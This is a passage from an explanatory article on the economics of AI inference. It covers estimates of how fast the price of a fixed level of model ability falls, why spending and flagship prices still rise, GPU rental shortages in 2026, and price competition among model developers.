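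Traffic affects cost more than any of these choices. In Patil's tests, Llama 3.1 8B cost $7.60 per million output tokens at one request per second, $0.79 at ten per second and $0.31 at full load. But at full load, users typically waited more than two seconds for an answer to start. When waiting times were limited to a level that would suit an interactive product, the lowest cost was $0.37.

Savings on one stage also don't reduce the cost of the other. DeepSeek's $0.52 per million output tokens consisted of $0.30 for writing and $0.22 for reading. Halving the cost of writing would lower the total by 29%, and halving the cost of reading would lower it by 21%.

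Rasymas and Kvedaras cite research showing that the quality losses from removing experts and from quantisation don't simply add up, so two methods that each pass a test alone may fail it when combined.

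## How fast has the price of a given level of ability fallen?

Compression and better serving lower the marginal cost c, but most companies keep that cost private. Researchers therefore study how much the price customers pay for the same ability falls each year. Their estimates range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. A tenfold fall means that output priced at a dollar costs 10 cents a year later.

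### Building a constant-ability price

The usual method has three steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score to hold fixed, usually the score of a well-known model.
2. At each date, find the lowest price among models on sale that score at least that well.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time. Its slope gives the rate of decline.

Epoch AI published the best-known results from this method in March 2025. One of its series tracks the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The series includes a model only if it scores at least 33% and costs less than every earlier model that reached that score.

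| Date | Cheapest qualifying model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The prices are weighted averages of three parts input to one part output. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, so its average is (3 × 30 + 60)/4 = $37.50.

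The price fell 312-fold in the 21 months between the first row and the last, or about 27-fold a year. The line fitted to all six points gives a steeper fall of 40-fold a year, because most of the fall came in the middle of the period.

The price of a model that scores at least 33% fell 115-fold between November 2023 and May 2024. Over the next seven months it fell by only 8%, although the score of the cheapest such model rose from 39% to 53%. The method doesn't measure that improvement because it treats all models at or above 33% the same.

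### Following the cheapest model

In an earlier estimate for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, *Welcome to LLMflation*, Appenzeller (2024) found that the price of matching GPT-3's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.06 three years later, a thousandfold drop, or tenfold a year. The price of matching a higher score, first reached by GPT-4, fell 62-fold in 20 months, or about twelvefold a year.

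The tenfold figure counts from November 2021, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the public. But Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, dates the $60 price to June 2020, when OpenAI launched its paid service for developers. Measured from then, the same fall is about fivefold a year. Appenzeller also searched only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and warned that developers can train on MMLU's questions.

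Epoch AI applied the method to six benchmarks and fitted a price trend for each score that had once been a record. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

The slowest rate, ninefold a year, is for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, over 18 months. The fastest, 900-fold a year, is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and it comes from four models released over seven months. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, from $7.50 to $0.12. The 900-fold rate comes from extending the fitted line to a full year, and no price in the data fell that much within a year.

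### Counting the whole answer

Price per token is misleading if newer models write more tokens to reach the same answer. Reasoning models do, so Epoch AI left them out. Gundlach and colleagues included them by calculating what it cost to run a whole benchmark: the tokens a model used, multiplied by the lowest prices on offer at the time. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted this equation:

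log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + d × time

The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 – s)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% is a larger change than going from 50% to 55%. The coefficient d measures how the cost of a given score changes over time. If time is in years, the cost falls by a factor of e^(–d) a year.

They ran the regression on every model and again on efficient models only, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

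| Benchmark | Fall per year, efficient models | 90% interval | Fall per year, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Practice AIME (competition maths) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

They summarize the fall in price as roughly five- to tenfold a year. The software result is based on only 13 observations, and its interval includes a price rise. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

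Another measure that covers the whole answer is cost-of-pass, the expected cost of getting one correct answer. If an attempt costs 1 cent and the model is right half the time, the cost-of-pass is 2 cents. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates by Erol, El and others (2025) that cost-of-pass fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 and 3.2-fold on AIME 2024, both sets of maths problems.

Coding costs appear to have fallen faster. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4 cost about $0.60 a task, and Llama 3.3 70B matched its score for $0.0014. Halving every two months is about a 65-fold fall a year. But three standard ways of fitting a line to the same points gave halving times from 1.7 to 2.4 months, or annual falls from 146-fold to 33-fold. Small differences in halving time become large differences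 in the annual rate, so the halving time is safer to quote.

The newest estimate of this kind, from Epoch AI in September 2026, is a 13-fold fall per year. The underlying study, by Emberson and Roodman, extends the cheapest-model method to the cost of completing tasks. It covers the period since 2023 and compares models, reasoning settings and limits on token use.

### Following every model on sale

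Customers often don't use the cheapest model that passes a test. Economists who measure inflation want to know how prices have changed across the whole market, with quality held constant.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built such an index from 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models. Zhu first combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability number per model, then fitted an equation for the models on sale in each month:

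log(price) = a + b × capability + month effect

The month effects show how the price of a given capability changes. This is a hedonic index, a method statisticians have long used for computers.

In Zhu's data, the average capability of models on sale rose by 1.46 standard deviations between January 2025 and July 2026. At a typical point in the period, a model one standard deviation more capable cost about 1.75 times as much, so the rise in capability alone would have multiplied the average price by 2.3. The average list price actually rose by about 11%, so the price of a given level of capability fell by about half in 18 months, or 38% a year. Zhu's full calculation, which lets the value of capability change over time, gives a fall of 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

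The whole decline came from better models being released at similar prices. Half of it occurred in two months, February and September 2025, as models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Zhu found no decline from January to July 2026, though the uncertainty interval includes a modest one.

Zhang and colleagues estimated that quality-adjusted prices on the OpenRouter marketplace fell faster, by about 70% a year, and that this decline also came from new models. An OECD price index covering several kinds of AI model fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or roughly 59% a year.

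Du used about 60 list prices for input tokens from 2020 to 2026 to estimate how fast prices fell for three tiers of model. The price halved every 1.10 years for economy models, every 1.55 years for mid-range models and every 3.59 years for flagship models. The flagship estimate is unreliable because the trend explains only 3% of the variation in flagship prices.

These rates are hard to interpret because Du defines the tiers by price. Economy models cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, and flagships cost more than $5. A model family that becomes cheap enough moves to another tier, so its largest price cuts may not appear in either trend. Du's example of a mid-range decline runs from GPT-4 at $30 to GPT-4.1 at $2, but $30 is a flagship price by the same definition. The tiers also don't hold ability fixed. When Du adjusted for quality, the cost fell by 99.3% between early 2023 and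 late 2025, or about sixfold a year, which is within Gundlach and colleagues' range.

The table puts the main estimates in the same units.

| Estimate | Period | What stays fixed | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | 2021–2024 | Score on MMLU | 10-fold (90%) |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 2021–2025 | Scores on six benchmarks | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold (98%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Score, counting all tokens used | about 5- to 10-fold (80–90%) |
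| Epoch AI, 2026 | since 2023 | Task completed | 13-fold (92%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2024–2026 | Capability, across a marketplace | 3.3-fold (70%) |
| OECD | 2023–2025 | Model quality | 2.4-fold (59%) |
| Zhu | 2025–mid-2026 | Capability, across all models | 1.7-fold (40%) |
| Du | 2020–2026 | Price tier | 1.2- to 1.9-fold (18–47%) |

Developers and investors usually care about the rates near the top, because those show how soon a cheap substitute appears for a particular ability. Measuring how much more AI a typical dollar buys requires something closer to Zhu's index. Weighting by use might narrow the gap between those rates and the index. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu found that prices fell about sevenfold a year when every model counted equally, and more than twentyfold when popular models counted for more. Both figures come from a single marketplace.

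### Why the estimates differ

The measured price of a given level of ability can depend heavily on the benchmark. In mid-December 2024, the cheapest model that matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond was Microsoft's Phi 4, at $0.12 per million tokens. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one, the cheapest match on the same day was Gemini 1.5 Pro, at $2.19, or 18 times as much.

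Phi 4 is the cheapest and last model in 9 of Epoch AI's 21 series, all of them on science, maths or coding tests. On Chatbot Arena it rated below GPT-4 Turbo. A small model may be better at tests than at conversation, so this gap doesn't prove that Microsoft trained Phi 4 on the test questions. But one model that is unusually good at tests can steepen many trends at once, and the cheapest-model method tends to select such models.

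More direct evidence suggests that developers' attention to tests inflates the measured rates of price decline. Zhu compared old and new models on ten benchmarks that had scores for both. Of the nine that could be checked, six showed signs that newer models scored better than their general ability would predict, as they would if test questions had leaked into their training data. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but under one method it reduced the annual fall in price from 59% to 32%. Epoch AI also suspects that developers have tuned models to benchmarks more often since 2024, when its fastest trends began.

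Measuring the price per token instead of the cost per answer can also overstate the decline. Epoch AI checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the tests and found similar rates. The largest gap was 400-fold against 200-fold a year. But that check can't show how much reasoning models would have changed the results.

Most studies also assume three input tokens for every output token, but in their earlier post, Gundlach and colleagues found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. The assumption fits AI agents poorly, because they send far more input per output token and reuse most of it from a cache. For software tasks, Gundlach and colleagues had no past cache prices, so they applied current ones to past dates.

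Timing explains part of the gap between early and late estimates. Du tested for breaks in prices and found the sharpest in May 2024. OpenAI launched GPT-4o that month at $5 per million input tokens, a sixth of GPT-4's original price, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek was selling DeepSeek-V2 for $0.14. A price series that includes that spring will fall steeply. When Epoch AI discarded its prices from before 2024, its median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Du's productivity index rose fourfold during 2024 but only 3.5% over the following year.

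Zhu's main index starts in January 2025, after that drop, but the start date does not fully explain its low rate. Versions that go back to February 2024 fall even more slowly, by 21–23% a year, with intervals that include no fall. Zhu's series for the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability more closely matches the earlier studies. From January 2025, the price in this series fell about 1.6-fold a year for the median level and 2.3-fold for the top quarter, which suggests that the decline in token prices has slowed since 2024.

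The 13-fold estimate from September 2026 does not necessarily contradict this, because it measures the cost of finished tasks and the two studies share little data. Zhu's series for completed tasks includes only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's lowest-cost frontier. It also applies token counts per task from the summer of 2026 to all earlier months. Zhu concludes that these data can neither establish a fall in the price per task nor test the 13-fold rate.

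Studies that track the same model over time find little decline in price, because developers rarely change an old model's list price. Zhu found that prices for existing models fell by 7% a year. Zhang and colleagues found price changes in fewer than 5% of monthly observations of closed models. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also follows the same products from month to month when it measures consumer software prices. By Zhu's main estimate, that method would miss about 86% of the quality-adjusted fall in AI prices.

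### Hardware, competition and algorithms

Appenzeller attributed the fall in prices to better chips, lower-precision arithmetic, more efficient software, smaller models, better training and competition from open-weight models, but didn't estimate how much each contributed. Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure the effects of three broader causes: hardware, competition and algorithms. They counted every technical improvement other than better chips as part of algorithms, including better training data and distillation.

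They used open-weight models to separate competition from the other causes of falling prices. Any company with suitable chips can serve an open-weight model, so a host that charged much more than its costs would lose customers to a cheaper one. If so, open-weight prices should stay close to cost and fall only when the cost falls. Closed models can be sold at a large margin, which shrinks when rivals appear. The difference between the price trends of open-weight and closed models is then a rough measure of competition's effect on prices.

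The calculation has three parts:

- Competition: divide the rate of decline for closed models by the rate for open-weight models.
- Hardware: use an estimate by Epoch AI that chips of a given performance become 30% cheaper each year, which is a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4.
- Algorithms: divide the open-weight rate by the hardware factor.

Their tables give rates for open-weight models and for all models together, which is enough for a rough version:

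| Factor by which price falls each year | GPQA Diamond | Practice AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The last three factors multiply to give the total. Algorithms contribute about threefold a year on both benchmarks, and competition explains nearly all the difference between the two benchmarks. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 70% of the fall on GPQA Diamond and about half on AIME.

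The agreement at about threefold is partly luck, because the 90% interval for the algorithms factor is 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME. The researchers' earlier post, which used different benchmarks and data, estimated algorithmic progress at three- to twelvefold a year. The threefold rate applies only to the most efficient open-weight models. Across all open-weight models, the hardware-adjusted price of a given score on GPQA Diamond rose slightly.

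An independent study of energy use gives a lower figure. It found a 3.1-fold improvement between 2023 and 2025, with hardware held constant. Gundlach and colleagues cite it as similar to their own result, but 3.1-fold over two years is only about 1.8-fold a year.

The hardware factor may be too small, which would make the algorithms factor too large. It measures the price of arithmetic, but the speed of a service often depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The installed chips could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of arithmetic as a year earlier. If chips improved in the same way during 2024 and 2025, the method would attribute some of the hardware gains to algorithms.

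Du reached a much more extreme result, attributing –0.9% of the fall in cost to hardware and 103.7% to technology. But Du's technology share is a residual, which covers whatever the measured inputs don't explain. It would include any fall in profit margins, so it is not good evidence that chips didn't matter.

### Prices and costs

The price p of a million tokens depends on the marginal cost c and the gross margin G:

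p = c/(1 – G)

If the margin falls from 80% to 50%, the price falls from five times the serving cost to twice the serving cost. That is a 2.5-fold drop without any technical improvement, about as much as competition contributed each year on AIME. Serving costs can also fall without a change in price. If a developer leaves a model's list price unchanged while its engineers halve the cost of serving it, a 50% margin becomes 75%.

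Open-weight prices are better evidence of cost than closed ones, but they are imperfect. A reader of the earlier post questioned whether the lowest price equals marginal cost, because hosts also choose how fast to serve each customer, and faster service costs more. The researchers agreed that this was a concern and said they used the cheapest host for each model to limit it. Hosts can also sell below cost to attract customers. The researchers removed listed prices of zero, which they took to be promotions.

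It is often unclear whether a price drop came from lower costs or lower margins. DeepSeek-R1 launched at $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du argues that this shows the high price of reasoning models came from market power, since no company could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. DeepSeek's own accounts support the claim that R1 was profitable at that price, because they show a margin of about 85% over chip rent at full list prices. But they don't include what it cost OpenAI to serve o1, which may have been a larger model. The 27-fold price gap could reflect OpenAI's margin, DeepSeek's efficiency or both.

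Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking profit margins explained the price trends it measured. Its later summary, *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), attributes the trends to both competition and efficiency.

Zhu's index uses list prices, so it also leaves out discounts for reused prompts, delayed processing and large contracts. If these discounts grew, the prices customers actually paid fell faster than the index suggests. Anthropic's contract discounts in the third quarter of 2026 are one sign that this may be happening.

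Costs can also rise while algorithms improve. A company that rents chips pays more per token in a shortage, as Anthropic did in 2026. The shortage may also have helped keep Zhu's index from falling early that year, by giving developers less reason to cut prices.

Technical progress can lower prices year after year, but cutting margins can lower them only until the margin reaches zero. A developer that starts with an 80% margin can cut its price fivefold before it sells at a loss. If its price fell 2.5-fold a year, the rate estimated for AIME, it would reach that point in about 21 months.

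## Why do spending and frontier prices rise while tokens get cheaper?

By most estimates, the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen several-fold a year, but total spending has risen. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was $433 million for all of 2023 and more than twenty times that for the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's figures. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that a typical group of existing customers was paying roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

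### Three parts of a bill

A customer's bill has three parts:

bill = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

Suppose a company uses a model to review contracts. Over a year, the token price falls to a fifth of what it was, but the company switches to a model that reasons for longer and sends it twice as many contracts.

| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 | one fifth |
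| Tokens per contract | 100,000 | 500,000 | 5× |
| Cost per contract | $1 | $1 | none |
| Contracts | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2× |
| Bill | $1,000 | $2,000 | 2× |

The company uses ten times as many tokens and pays twice as much in total. If the new model had used the same number of tokens per contract as the old one, the bill would have fallen to $400, even with twice as many contracts.

### The cost of running the best model

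Gundlach and colleagues at MIT calculated the cost of running the highest-scoring model available at each date on GPQA Diamond, the practice AIME and SWE-bench Verified. That cost rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, while the cost of matching a fixed score fell. In their illustration, tokens become 10 times cheaper, but raising the score by 1% takes 100 times as much inference, so the best result costs 10 times as much as before.

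The range is wide because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark. The data also cover the period when reasoning models arrived, so part of the rise may be a one-time jump. OpenAI's o3 is an extreme case from that period, costing about $3,000 per task at its high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

One cause is model size, because a model that uses more weights for each token needs more chip time to produce it. Developers of closed models don't publish their sizes, but prices are some evidence of them. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, costs $4 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) guesses that OpenAI earns a 50% gross margin and that Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, a GPT-5.5 token costs nearly four times as much to produce as a Kimi K2.6 token, and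 the rest of the price gap is margin.

The other cause is longer reasoning, which has steeply diminishing returns. In a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, 100 times more inference raised the score on competition maths from about 20% to about 80%. The philosopher Toby Ord compared this with the chart's other panel, where 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. Ord argues that this kind of training helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, so a developer has to pay for more inference on every answer to get the benefit.

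Developers can also spend on inference instead of training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 takes about 25 times more inference. Each extra token helps larger models more on hard, long tasks and smaller models more on easy ones.

Higher spending explains more of the progress on some benchmarks than on others. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among the most cost-efficient models, GPQA Diamond scores improved about half as fast once they held the cost of running the benchmark constant. Spending mattered much less on the other two benchmarks. On AIME, a model limited to 10 cents matched a $1 model's score about three months later.

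### Old scores with fewer tokens

Newer models can often reach an old score with far fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at its high reasoning setting, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at its low setting in December 2025.

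Future AGI's *GPT 5.2 Chat latest vs o4-mini* lists output prices of $4.40 per million tokens for o4-mini and $14 for GPT-5.2. The comparison, leaving out input tokens, is therefore:

- o4-mini: 43 million tokens at $4.40 per million = $189
- GPT-5.2: 5 million tokens at $14 per million = $70

The price per token more than tripled in eight months, while the cost of getting the same result fell by almost two thirds.

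Other releases show the same pattern. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Fabisevich (2026), in *The Cost Of Intelligence Isn’t Going Up, Your Expectations Are*, points to a benchmark on which GPT-5.5 at medium effort beat GPT-5.4 at its highest effort while using far fewer tokens, though the evidence is one chart on a personal blog.

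Epoch AI uses this evidence to argue against Ord's view that inference costs will be a lasting burden. If a complex job costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it, and costs then fall tenfold a year, the job costs $500 two years later. Epoch AI also cautions that very small models may never work well as general agents, and that models distilled from larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

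Both sides can be right because they describe different customers. Customers who keep buying the same result pay less each year, while those who always want the best available result pay more because the best models can make good use of more and more tokens.

### How agents multiply tokens

Agents usually send the model their whole history at every step, so token use grows faster than the number of steps. If each step adds k tokens to the history, the total that the model reads over n steps is:

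k × n(n + 1)/2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole history at every step, a 50-step task ends with a history of 100,000 tokens, but the model reads 2.55 million tokens in total. A 100-step task doubles the history and raises the total to 10.1 million, about four times as many. Prompt caching makes most of that reading cheap, but the customer still pays something for it.

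Figures from 2026 show the scale of token use at several companies. Epoch AI cites OpenRouter data showing that the average request has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, while requests from coding agents average around 25,000 input tokens. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 700 million each. That equals roughly 3,500 average OpenRouter requests per employee per day, far more than people could type. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens.

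Research can use tokens quickly too. Sacra describes an Anthropic project in which about 950 Claude agents searched biological data for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens, or about 220,000 per agent. Even if all of them were output tokens billed at $50 per million, the highest rate Sacra lists, the search would have cost $10,500.

Agents also changed how business subscriptions are priced. According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*, Anthropic used to sell seats at $40 or $200 a month, which worked only while most people used a small part of their allowance. Scripts and agents can use far more than a person. Anthropic now charges $10 or $20 for a seat and bills tokens separately, so the customer pays when an agent runs longer than expected.

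### Flagship list prices

If list prices followed the price of a fixed ability, the most expensive models would by now cost pennies per million tokens. They don't.

| Model | Release | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $60 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $15 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | $10 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $14 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $30 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | $75 |
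| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $40 |

OpenAI's flagship price fell sixfold between 2023 and late 2025, then tripled in about five months. Introl's *GPT-5.2* (2026) gives the increase from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus line from $75 for Claude 3 Opus, as listed by the software-purchasing firm Vendr, to $20 for Opus 5.5, but it introduced the Fable line above Opus at $50. Flagship prices therefore mostly reflect what developers think customers will pay for the current best model.

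The cost of using a model can also fall while its list prices stay the same. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 kept its predecessor's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. But Forkast reports that Anthropic cut the charge for rereading stored prompts from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. In the 50-step example, the model reads 100,000 new tokens and rereads 2.45 million stored ones, so the input cost falls from $3.45 to about $1.61, excluding any charge for storing the prompts.

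### How demand responds to price

Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but Nolan reports that total revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion.

This doesn't show that the cuts brought in enough extra usage to make up for the lower prices. Without them, revenue at the same usage would have been about $17.6 billion, so they lowered the average price by only about 3%, while the rest of the business grew by 52%. If the cuts had caused all that growth, each 1% off the price would have raised usage by about 15%, which is implausible. Most of the growth must have come from better models, new customers and more agents, and the estimate can't show how much came from the cuts.

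OpenAI made a much larger cut on 30 July, lowering the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, by 80% and citing efficiency gains, according to The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts*. In the week ending 18 August, Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. But customers have to buy five times as many Luna tokens as before the cut for OpenAI's revenue from the model to recover, and the ranking doesn't show whether they did.

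Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that companies were pushing back against their AI bills, and that one critic considered some open models as good "without the price tag". Anthropic later dropped a plan to raise Sonnet 5's price from $2 and $10 per million tokens to $3 and $15. It didn't explain why, but The Stack points to competition from open-weight models and companies' concern about their fast-growing AI budgets.

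### The Jevons effect

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper steam power. People often apply the same argument to AI, saying that if tokens become cheaper, customers will buy so many more that spending rises.

Whether that happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly usage responds to price. If usage is proportional to p^(–ε), then spending, which is price times usage, is proportional to p^(1–ε). A fivefold fall in price has these effects:

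| Elasticity ε | Tokens used | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2× | 0.45× |
| 1 | 5× | unchanged |
| 1.43 | 10× | 2× |
| 2 | 25× | 5× |

Spending rises only if ε is above 1. The contract-reviewing company matches the third row only if the lower price caused all of its extra usage. If it bought more because the new model did the job better, its demand would have risen even at the old price, so the Jevons effect isn't the explanation.

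SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes this second kind of growth, arguing that demand for tokens is shifting upwards and is "relatively inelastic (for now)" because AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. If so, neither raising nor lowering prices would change the number of customers much. Epoch AI estimates that total token use has grown around tenfold a year, but model abilities improved and prices fell at the same time, so we can't infer ε from that growth.

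Cheaper tokens don't raise spending when customers already have all the output they want, or when tokens are a small part of what a task costs. Suppose a task uses $2 of tokens and $8 of a person's time to check the result. A fivefold fall in the token price lowers the full cost from $10 to $8.40. With an elasticity of 1.43 for finished tasks, the number of tasks rises by 28%, and spending on tokens falls by about 74%.

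Human time can cost more than tokens. Rolfes estimated in July 2026 that a typical business task cost about $2.56 with Claude Opus 4.8 and about $5.83 with the cheapest model, because the cheapest model failed more often and people had to spend time on the failures. A business in that position could respond to cheaper tokens by buying a better model instead of more output from the cheap one.

### Scarce chips

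Efficiency gains lower the cost of a token only if the price of chip time holds steady, and that price rose sharply in 2026.

| Chip and measure | Date | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 | $1.70 |
| H100, one-year contract | March 2026 | $2.35 |
| H100, Ornn index | early August 2026 | $2.69 |
| H100, Ornn index | 7 September 2026 | $3.28 |
| B200, Ornn index | early March 2026 | $2.31 |
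| B200, Ornn index | April 2026 | $4.95 |
| B200, Ornn index | 7 September 2026 | $6.75 |

SemiAnalysis compiled the contract prices from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The spring figures for the B200 come from the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, and the summer and autumn figures come from a Korean report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The cloud company Nebius also raised its on-demand prices by 17–21% from 1 October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026).

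Measures of GPU rental prices don't always agree. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual deals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Because measures can differ this way, the B200's implied price of $9.52 on 28 November, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), can't safely be treated as a continuation of the table.

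At a GPU rent of $3.28 an hour instead of $2, DeepSeek's cost per million output tokens would have been $0.49 instead of $0.30. The B200's rent on the Ornn index rose 2.9-fold between March and September. At the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, offsetting that increase would take almost a year. Companies that had signed multi-year contracts earlier didn't pay these rents, so the average cost rose by less. Anthropic paid the higher rates only on its short-term compute.

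Tunguz notes that every major model release since September 2025 came before or alongside a jump in the B200's price. Releases are so frequent that some would coincide with price jumps by chance, but there are other signs of strong demand. SemiAnalysis names agents as the most visible cause. It also describes limits on supply: memory chips cost four to five times as much as a year earlier, server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators delayed new data centres. AI developers renewed their leases on older chips, which kept those chips off the market.

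Epoch AI estimated in May that token demand was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to serve a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold. It calculated that if all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips ran Kimi K2.6, they could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. It put potential demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, which is well below the first figure but could far exceed the second. Any shortage is therefore likely to be worst for agents with long histories.

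If demand outruns capacity, Epoch AI expects large models to become more expensive and be used mainly for work that justifies the price, such as coding, while most people move to smaller models that keep improving. Anthropic has already lowered usage limits during busy hours and encouraged customers to work at quieter times.

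## Can developers recover large fixed costs when prices keep falling?

A shortage of chips can hold prices up for a while. But if several companies sell equally good models and have chips to spare, competition pushes the price of a token towards the cost of producing it, and at that price nothing is left to cover development.

### Two sellers with equally good models

Suppose companies A and B have each spent $1 billion developing models that customers can't tell apart. Each can serve a million tokens for $4, and each has enough chips for the whole market. If A charges $10, B can charge $9.90 and take every customer. A then has a reason to charge $9.80. The undercutting stops only at $4, where neither company recovers any of its $1 billion.

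Because development costs are sunk, they don't stop developers from undercutting each other and driving prices down. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883.

A company that expects this may not train a second model. If A has already released its model, B can expect to lose $1 billion by matching it, so A may keep the market to itself and continue charging $10. To avoid both outcomes, the sellers have to differ in some way. If A's serving cost is $3 and B's is $4, for example, A can charge just under $4 and keep every customer. It then earns about $1 per million tokens and needs to sell a quadrillion tokens to recover its development cost, which is about six weeks of OpenRouter's total traffic at the October 2026 rate.

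### One year of falling prices

Serving costs fall too, and what matters is how fast they fall compared with the price. Take a model that sells for $10 per million tokens and costs $4 to serve. In a year, the market price of its ability falls fivefold, to $2, and its serving cost falls threefold, to $1.33. The margin drops from $6 to about $0.67, so the developer has to sell nine times as many tokens to earn the same gross profit. In general, if p and c are the old price and cost and p′ and c′ are the new ones, volume has to grow by a factor of:

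(p – c)/(p′ – c′)

The answer is very sensitive to the serving cost:

| Fall in serving cost | New serving cost | Margin at a price of $2 | Volume needed for the same gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | $1.60 | $0.40 | 15× |
| 3-fold | $1.33 | $0.67 | 9× |
| 4-fold | $1.00 | $1.00 | 6× |
| 5-fold | $0.80 | $1.20 | 5× |

In the threefold case, nine times the volume brings in 1.8 times the revenue and triples the bill for chips. If both trends continued, the price would fall below the serving cost after about 21 months, and sellers would have to stop cutting prices or subsidise customers. Rolfes also sees prices falling faster than costs in 2026. Each new generation of models and chips lowers serving costs two- to threefold, but some sellers cut their prices fourfold within one generation, which reduced their margins.

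A developer can avoid falling prices by replacing its old model. After a year it usually sells a better one at about the old model's original price, but it has to pay for development again.

### A few large firms

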